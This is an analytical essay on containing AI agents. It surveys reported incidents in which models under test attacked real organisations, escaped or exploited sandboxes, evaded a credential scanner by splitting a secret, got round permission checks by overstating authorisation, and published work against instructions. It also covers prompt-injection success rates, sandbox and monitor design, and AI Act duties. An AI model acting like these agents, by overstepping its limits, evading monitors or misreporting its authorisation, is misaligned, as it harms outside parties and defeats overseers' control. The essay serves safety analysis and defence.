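In April, an Anthropic model escaped a restricted sandbox after researchers told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). OpenAI's barriers failed again in September, even though the company had strengthened them, and a research agent reached an outside chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

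### The boundary that wasn't there

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access. But Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had supplied the environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them online. The six runs made up three incidents:

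- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

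Anthropic found the first signs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified the three incidents the next day. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that the review had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model had accidentally disabled its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented it from stopping. It then broke into an outsider's system, and the run ended only when it had used up its computing budget. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

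Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that isn't a failure rate for sandboxes, because Anthropic hasn't said how many of those environments were online, and the online ones had no barrier to test.

OpenAI had a very similar case with the same partner. Its models broke into a real website that shared a name with a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. A source told Axios that the sandboxes had internet access for realism, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on how the tests should run. If so, one side may have thought an environment was sealed while the other thought it was online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the weakness was in the supply chain for tests, which seems right about the open connections.

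### The boundary left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools for their work on simulated company networks, and because a human attacker would have had access too. Virtual machines separated the agents from the Institute's other systems, but according to AISI's *Incident Report*, nothing limited what the agents could do to people outside.

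The Institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The Institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases this was because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

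Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The setting was much the same for both, which suggests that a tier based only on network access would miss a relevant difference between the models. The evidence is weak, though, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind.

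In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules. The Institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

No agent escaped the sandbox into the Institute's other systems in any of the 122 runs. But none tried to, so the runs provide very little evidence about how strong the sandbox was.

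The time it took to discover each incident varied enormously:

| Incident | How people found out | Time from first breach to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Hugging Face** | Security alert | Nearly eight weeks, though one team saw signs at once |
| **OpenAI, September** | Monitoring of research models | 15 minutes |
| **Anthropic, first three** | Review of old transcripts | Up to about three months |
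| **Anthropic, fourth** | Wider review of old transcripts | About seven months |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | General security monitoring | About three days |

Once staff at the Institute saw the alert, they stopped every run within an hour. But their monitoring checked for unusual traffic in general and wasn't designed to watch the agents while they worked. Most of the damage in these incidents took hours or days, so live monitoring could have prevented much of it.

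### Operational failure or misaligned model

Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July, it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The models' instructions stated that they were offline, and the models treated the systems they found as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped on its own, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign.

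By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational failure and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

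Experiments had weakened the July explanation. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had no meaningful effect on the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown single results without the earlier context, were also much more likely to identify them as coming from a real system.

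When Anthropic reran the research model's incident, the model kept attacking most of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When it was given clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated. This was true, so the result is a poor guide to what they would do on a real network.

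How much credit a repaired sandbox should get depends on which explanation is right. If the incidents were purely operational, closing the connection would fix the problem. If the models were also reckless, an operator can't rely on a model's restraint to limit the damage the next time someone misconfigures an environment. The September account fits the evidence better, but it doesn't make the operational failure less important. Anthropic still believes none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

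### What follows for released products

All these cybersecurity tests used models without some of the protections in released products. Testers remove them because refusals and blocks would hide what the model can do. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

On the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce the rate of attempts to compromise the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked its first three incidents. The checks in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

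*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. The tasks in the incidents were also unusual. They instructed the model to attack something, some were impossible, and Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

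Still, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough if production use is thousands of times greater than testing. Some customers also work without the usual protections, including partners Anthropic has given access to Mythos 5. Milder versions of the behaviour have also appeared outside attack exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and found minimal effects.

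The missing safeguards matter less when the question is how much credit containment deserves. OpenAI and Anthropic left those safeguards off in their test environments, which gave the environments a containment credit. Anthropic wrote in July that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The incidents are poor evidence about ordinary products, but they directly show what can happen when developers grant a large credit without checking that the containment works.

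### What the developers changed

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model that had led the Hugging Face attack. It tightened its safeguards at each stage from research to release and set clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. This training could reduce how often models try to cross a boundary, whereas a stronger sandbox reduces only the share of attempts that succeed.

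Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and set rules for outside testers.

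The company also searched recent internal tests for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software to reach something off limits. It did find configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none led to damage outside the sandbox.

Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The cut-off will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

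The UK AI Security Institute still allows internet access but now requires staff to justify it each time. It is adding detailed network controls, live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

Cutting off the internet prevents a test from showing whether an agent respects the limits of real websites, which agents failed to do in the October cases. Anthropic could build copies of websites, but its own experiments show that a model's behaviour is hard to interpret when the model states that everything around it is simulated. A developer that tests only offline may therefore learn about some problems from its staff or customers.

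### How much credit is left

Some people conclude from this record that developers should rely little on containment for the strongest models. OpenAI had tested the sandbox that failed, and agents got past the rebuilt package service within days. Each new model may also find flaws that the last one missed. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, although their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. On this view, a developer should choose the other safeguards on the assumption that the sandbox might fail.

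The opposing conclusion is that layered and tested containment can still earn credit. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees the Hugging Face break-in as mainly a failure of containment and argues that long-established security basics still determine the outcome. The incidents give this view some support. Nobody had to defeat a barrier in the Anthropic and UK incidents, so they don't show that good barriers fail. In the Hugging Face case, monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere would probably have caught the agents in time. The September breach got through one layer, but another detected it quickly, though OpenAI then took hours to stop the work.

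The layers have to be independent, however, and a monitor that relies on a model's own account of events can fail for the same reason as the model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's explanation that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the company was testing them against incidents it already knew about.

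Both conclusions leave open how to count the chance that a boundary is missing altogether. An agent that tries to get out can succeed because the environment is already open, or because it breaks through a closed boundary:

chance of escape = chance it is open + (chance it is closed × chance the agent breaks through)

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a weaker model gets through a closed boundary once in 1,000 attempts and a stronger one once in ten. The containment credit is 1 divided by the chance of escape:

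| Environments left open by mistake | Credit for the weaker model | Credit for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1,000 | 10 |
| **1 in 10,000** | About 900 | About 10 |
| **1 in 100** | About 90 | About 9 |

If one environment in 100 is open by mistake, the weaker model's credit falls by more than 90%, because the model is much more likely to escape through that mistake than by breaking the barrier. Checking the connections before each run would restore most of the lost credit. The same checks hardly help with the stronger model, which requires a better barrier or live monitoring that can block an escape.

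The case for giving containment little credit is strongest when a capable model faces a single barrier, and OpenAI's experience supports it. For weaker models, the larger problem in 2026 may have been that nobody checked the connection. Adding layers could justify giving a capable model's containment more credit, but the developers' evidence for their new layers comes mostly from replaying old incidents and attacking their own systems. A developer should withdraw any credit when someone finds a way through, because other agents may learn of it before staff can close it.

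## How much the setting changes measured risk

Even a boundary that works as intended has openings, because an agent has to receive material and return a result. The best measurements of what can go wrong at these openings are of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes without having to pick a victim. The attacker also doesn't have to break through a barrier, because the agent uses access that the user gave it.

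### Coding, browsing and operating a computer

Anthropic tested how often its models follow such instructions in different kinds of work. In the tests of coding and computer use (working through the screen, as a person would), the attacks came from Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that had trained on the same scenarios. The browser test used attacks first tried on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. All these results are for models that reason before they act.

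| Test | Scenarios × attempts | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | 40 × 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 0.3% |
| **Coding, stronger attacker** | 40 × 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 19.47% |
| **Computer use** | 14 × 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2.25% |
| **Browser** | 110 × 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0.28% |

The extra safeguards are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

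Coding looks like the most dangerous work for Fable 5.1 mainly because of another model's responses. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a possible request for dangerous cyber or biological help, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and all the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8. In the computer-use test, only 10% of requests went to Opus 4.8. The rows for these two tests therefore mostly compare different models.

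Sonnet 5 allows a cleaner comparison because it handled all its own coding requests. It was more vulnerable when operating a computer than when coding, until Gray Swan introduced the stronger coding attacker. Computer use was also riskier for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's separate benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none involving calls to other software tools.

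These results don't support a fixed ranking of coding and browsing by risk. They also show that the number of attempts matters. In the first coding test, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of 4.5. But the number of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked fell only from 31 to 18, and against the stronger attacker it fell only from 38 to 36. A company gets much more from the probes if it also cuts off an attacker after a few failures.

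Anthropic considers the stronger coding attacker a stress test, and I think that's the right reading of the 57%. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

### What the success rates leave out

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported very different attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded across 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

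Two months later, most of the risk in the more dangerous setting was gone in a newer model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April system card, reports that a single attempt on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.43% of the time in computer use, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. A rule written in February that treated computer use as far riskier than coding would soon have been out of date.

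Comparing one system card with the next can also mislead. The Decoder reported in July that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. The September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the rise doesn't mean Opus 5 got worse.

A bigger gap is that these tests measure how often an attack works once the agent has met it. Anthropic chose its browser environments so that the model always would. In real use, the setting also determines how often hostile text reaches the agent:

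successful attacks = items read × share that are hostile × success rate per attack

Suppose an agent reads a million items a year. One in a million items in the company's own files is hostile, compared with one in 10,000 on the open web. These shares are invented, but the success rates below are Fable 5.1's from the first coding test and the browser test, without the extra safeguards.

| | Hostile items a year | Success rate | Successful attacks a year |
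|---|---|---|---|
| **Company files** | 1 | 9.26% | 0.09 |
| **Open web** | 100 | 2.64% | 2.6 |

The web is almost 30 times as risky here, although each attack on it is less likely to work. A company that wants to count a restricted setting as reducing risk therefore needs to know who can put text in front of the agent, which the published attack success rates don't show.

With the browser safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true rate would probably be below about 0.27%, or roughly one successful attack every four years in this example. But ten attempts on the same scenario aren't independent, and the attacks were designed for an older model, so I wouldn't rely on that limit.

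In outside tests, measured risk also varies widely between models. *FrontierBreach*, from the AI security company PromptArmor, adds attacks to long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The margins of error are around four percentage points for most of these, so the order of Astra and Fable 5.2 is uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst models is clear. A tier based only on the agent's setting would miss that gap.

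A capability tier might miss how easily a model can be hijacked, or even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra, was hijacked in 33.3% of the attacks. A more capable model may be harder to hijack but more dangerous if hijacked.

### Fewer permission requests

If a boundary limits what an agent can damage, people don't need to approve as many of its actions. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Code in October 2025 by adding sandboxing. The user decides in advance which files and sites the agent may use, and the agent asks only when it needs something else. In Anthropic's internal testing, this cut permission requests by 84%.

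Anthropic's documentation gives approval fatigue as one reason for sandboxing. With fewer permission requests, people might take each one more seriously. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes the company's broader argument that safety should rest on fixed limits on file access, network access and execution, not only on permission requests or the model's own behaviour.

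The 84% figure measures saved interruptions, and Anthropic hasn't published accident rates with and without the sandbox. Whether replacing requests with a sandbox improves safety depends on which requests disappear. Suppose five of the original 100 requests are for harmful actions, and a tired user catches two of them. If all five would cross the sandbox boundary, they are among the 16 requests that remain, and a more attentive user might catch four. If all five stay inside the boundary, as deleting the project's own files would, the user isn't asked and all five go ahead. The damage would then be limited to what the agent can reach, which is acceptable if the agent is working on a copy of the project but much less so if it is working on the only version.

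A sandbox may restrict less than the user thinks. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands, but not the program's file tools or connections to outside services, which run directly on the user's computer. Putting the whole program in a container or virtual machine restricts those as well. Two companies could therefore both truthfully report using a sandbox but have quite different protection.

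### Microsoft's repair agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and fixes faults in cloud systems, so it can't do its job in a sealed machine. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) describes four incidents that led the company's engineers to move the agent's controls out of its reach.

| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|
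| When its GitHub access expired, it read its own source code, rebuilt the login process and prompted a researcher to complete it. It saved the new credentials. | Moved the agent's code and tools into a separate virtual machine, away from the software that controls it |
| Asked to read a screenshot, it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition service | Blocked outgoing connections by default |
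| During an investigation, it came across a customer's credential, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it | Began piloting a filter that removes secrets before the model reads them |
| Told to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks, it lost access to the logs after the third and went ahead anyway | Began building an independent check of each action, its target and the evidence for it |

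None of these cases involved an attacker. The first two are good evidence for isolation, since a barrier outside the agent's control could have stopped both. In the last two, the agent acted within its legitimate access. In one, any sandbox that let the agent investigate the customer's code would also have let it reach the credential. In the other, the agent was authorized to shut down virtual machines.

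Microsoft also stopped putting real credentials inside the virtual machine. When the agent needs to upload code, its tools get a placeholder that works for one request to one destination. A proxy outside the machine checks the request and only then adds the real credential. A hijacked agent could still misuse the request it is making, but it couldn't steal a credential to use later.

For now, the agent can read without asking, a person has to approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft wants to let low-risk changes through without approval, but admits that this is the least settled part of the design. The same command might restart a test server or a server that a hospital depends on, so a list of permitted commands isn't enough.

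Microsoft gives no incident rates from before or after the redesign, so its account is more useful for understanding how the controls work than for measuring how much risk they remove. The default setting also matters. According to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, the agent had unrestricted network access by default, and a private network was recommended for production use. The August article describes connections as blocked by default. Microsoft may have changed the product in between, but a customer who kept the June default would have had little network containment to claim credit for.

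The engineers argue that better models will make mistakes rarer without reducing the damage from each one. That seems right and is a good reason to assess permissions separately from the model. The model still matters, though, because an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes with the same permissions causes about a tenth of the expected harm.

### Is internal use safer than public use?

A model is probably safer while only its developer's staff can use it. Staff are unlikely to use it to attack the company, and the company can monitor them and withdraw their access. Once the model is public, anyone can try to misuse it, and an attack that works on one account may work on thousands.

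OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a long-running model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted its work publicly.

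OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it. The result was harmless, even useful, but OpenAI couldn't take it back, just as it couldn't have taken back a leaked trade secret.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command for containing a credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the command ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that judged single actions might have approved them all.

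Longer tasks are riskier even if the model's behaviour never changes. Suppose each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being seriously harmful. The chance of at least one such action is then 0.05% in a task of 50 actions and almost 10% in a task of 10,000. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the chance per action may also rise during a task.

OpenAI paused access, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When staff replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low-severity. One was a command that would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to kill if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in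 the following weeks.

Anthropic has seen similar behaviour among its own staff's agents. Its monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but that rate could still produce up to 1,000 cases in ten million completions. Internal agents may also have access to source code and infrastructure that no customer has.

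Anthropic now considers catastrophic harm from external use of misaligned models "unlikely compared with internal usage" (*Risk Report*, 2026).

Public release isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's comparison covers only misalignment, and criminals who want help with an attack are a much bigger problem after release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published incident rates that would allow a comparison of the two settings, and both can see more of what happens inside their own systems. Internal use also has an advantage. OpenAI could spot the failures and pause access because only a few people were using the model and their use was monitored.

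The advantage of internal deployment comes from monitoring and small scale, and a company can lose both while the model stays internal, so I would not treat a deployment as lower risk just because it is internal. A developer that gives a new model broad access to its systems for days at a time should need stronger evidence about the model's behaviour than one that lets a few researchers use it for short tasks.

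### Harm that people carry out of the sandbox

A sandbox does not correct an agent's work. If the shop's coding agent writes a flawed fix to the payment code on a sealed machine and a person releases it, customers get the same flaw as if the agent had had open internet access. Bad financial or medical advice is similar, because it does harm when someone follows it.

An attacker could hide an instruction in a customer's bug report telling the agent to weaken a check in the payment code. The agent could obey without a network connection, as long as it had permission to edit the code. The Agents Rule of Two would let a sealed agent run without supervision because it can't change outside systems, but somebody still has to review the code before it goes live.

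Anthropic warns about two of these leftover risks in its documentation for Claude Code. A sandboxed agent that can edit the project can damage its code, and one with network access can leak data it has read. The user's prompts and the files Claude reads still go to the model provider's servers, so a local sandbox won't satisfy a rule that confidential files must never leave the building.

Suppose the shop's agent writes 1,000 repairs a year and ten of them (1%) have a serious flaw. If reviewers catch eight of those, two reach customers whether or not the agent had a network connection, because the sandbox helps only by making each repair wait for a review. If the reviewers get used to approving everything and catch only two, eight reach customers.

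For this kind of harm, the containment credit should be close to zero, and any reduction in other requirements should depend on how good the review is. The shop could measure review quality by slipping repairs with known flaws into the queue and counting how many its reviewers find.

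## Who checks the environment, and who answers when it changes

The shop can test its reviewers with planted faults, but the result is useful only while every repair goes through them. If someone later lets the agent release small fixes directly, the test no longer reflects how the shop works. A tier based on the environment therefore depends on someone knowing what that environment is currently like.

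It is hard to keep track of a deployment environment because it can change in an afternoon. An engineer might add a site to the allowlist, connect a new tool or paste in a password to get past an error, and even the organization's security staff may not hear about it.

A sandbox that blocks too little is more dangerous than one that blocks too much, and the mistake is harder to notice. When a sandbox blocks too much, the agent can't do its work and someone complains within the hour. When it blocks too little, the agent works as well as before, or better, so nobody has a reason to look. Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran online for months before anyone noticed.

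### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

After those incidents, Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In August 2026, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

By default, a cybersecurity test has to run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Someone has to verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted limits.

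Before the evaluation, the tester has the model attack its own sandbox. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely and run it offline, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants a long trial because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. The tester also confirms that the task can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.

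Every prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Anthropic wants these written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. During the run, a monitor given the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

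These practices don't apply to customers who use models such as Claude Fable 5 with their normal safeguards. Anthropic gives two reasons. Released models come with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity as it happens, whereas testers often work without them. Cybersecurity tests also reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners who use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

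The division is sensible for cyberattacks, because the classifiers stop some of the attacks that the sandbox would otherwise have to contain. It helps less with ordinary accidents, because a classifier that looks for malware won't necessarily stop a shop's agent from deleting the customer database, and nobody at Anthropic checks what that agent can reach. The practices also make mistakes less likely, but they leave most of the checking to the testers, so outsiders have no proof that the sandbox is sealed.

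### Provider and deployer duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. For high-risk systems, the deployer has many of the duties that require knowledge of the setting where the system is used.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident,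 it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer also takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

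### What counts as a substantial modification

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it wasn't foreseen or planned in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the provider had assessed. The system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets those requirements. Under general EU product guidance, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

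CERRE, a research centre on regulation, recommends that the Commission classify changes by whether they alter the model or the surrounding system. Model changes include further training, while system changes include new tools, data sources or instructions, weaker filters, and different arrangements for human oversight. Under this approach, giving an agent a new tool could require reassessment, just as retraining its model could.

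Small adjustments can be hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score job applicants need to be shortlisted. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change.

In another example, a hospital uses software from several vendors. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. As planned in its original assessment, the first vendor releases an update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm software. Assessing each product separately would miss the problem, and an agent that relies on other agents could fail in the same way.

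The rule has other gaps. A provider that describes many future changes in its original assessment may need fewer new assessments. CERRE finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, which may not know much about how thousands of customers use its model. A series of small updates could also add up to a large change, much as trailers accumulated at Texas City, so CERRE suggests periodically checking their combined effect.

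CERRE also wants the rule to exclude routine updates, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple and Microsoft are among the members that provided support or input for the series, and both would benefit from a narrow rule. The argument is still reasonable, because a company that needs a full assessment for every security fix may delay the fix.

General-purpose agents fit the rule poorly because they have no original high-risk assessment to compare a change with. An agent with access to a whole company's systems might start ranking job applicants as part of a broader task, even though nobody deployed it for that. The shop's coding agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop could give it live credentials without triggering a new assessment under the Act.

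### Real-world tests and internal use

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", the Act's term for temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An unfinished system that is exempt in a laboratory can therefore lose the exemption when it moves to a trial with the public.

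*Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets providers of high-risk systems run real-world trials under a plan that covers the aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. CERRE adds that providers must register the trial, accept official oversight and obtain the participants' informed consent. A new provision, *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), lets member states allow real-world trials for further types of regulated product.

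General-purpose models have no equivalent route. Developers often try out unreleased models on public comparison sites, with a random share of their users, or with selected business customers. CERRE considers it unclear whether these trials count as exempt research, real-world testing or a market release.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model used only by its developer's staff. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments on both sides. The best argument for coverage is that the Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An American developer whose staff in Paris use an internal coding agent could fall under this wording.

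The main argument against covering internal use is that the Act's rules for general-purpose models, unlike its rules for systems, refer only to placing a model on the market. The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo responds to the first point that companies usually build an internal model into a system with tools and permissions, and that putting this system into service could bring the model under the Act too. He concludes that the Act arguably covers internal use unless the research exemption applies, but arguably doesn't cover testing before internal use.

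That reading is plausible for a coding agent that staff use every day. It is less certain for a model that does AI research, because its developer could describe the whole activity as scientific. A developer that plans to release a model has less room for argument, since the EU's code of practice expects it to assess severe risks during development too.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is more explicit. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large frontier developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models. Many rules leave out internal use, and SB 53 covers it only for the largest harms and developers.

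Much of the European law on high-risk systems doesn't apply yet. The dates below for deployers come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The other European dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Start date | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU duties for general-purpose models** | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Yes |
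| **SB 53, including the duty on internal use** | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| **EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems** | 2 December 2027 | No |
| **EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products** | 2 August 2028 | No |

The technical standards are late as well. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards that would help companies show compliance, and it covers quality management. For now, a company that misjudges its agent's environment is more likely to answer to its customers, under contracts and general law, than to an AI regulator.

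### Ways to check a claimed environment

A company that wants credit for a controlled environment could support its claim in several ways.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | Which connections and permissions existed on the day | Anything that changes afterwards |
| **Logs** | What the agent did through recorded channels | Unrecorded channels, and logs that nobody can find |
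| **Technical attestation** | That a particular computer started with approved software | Flaws in that software, and connections elsewhere |
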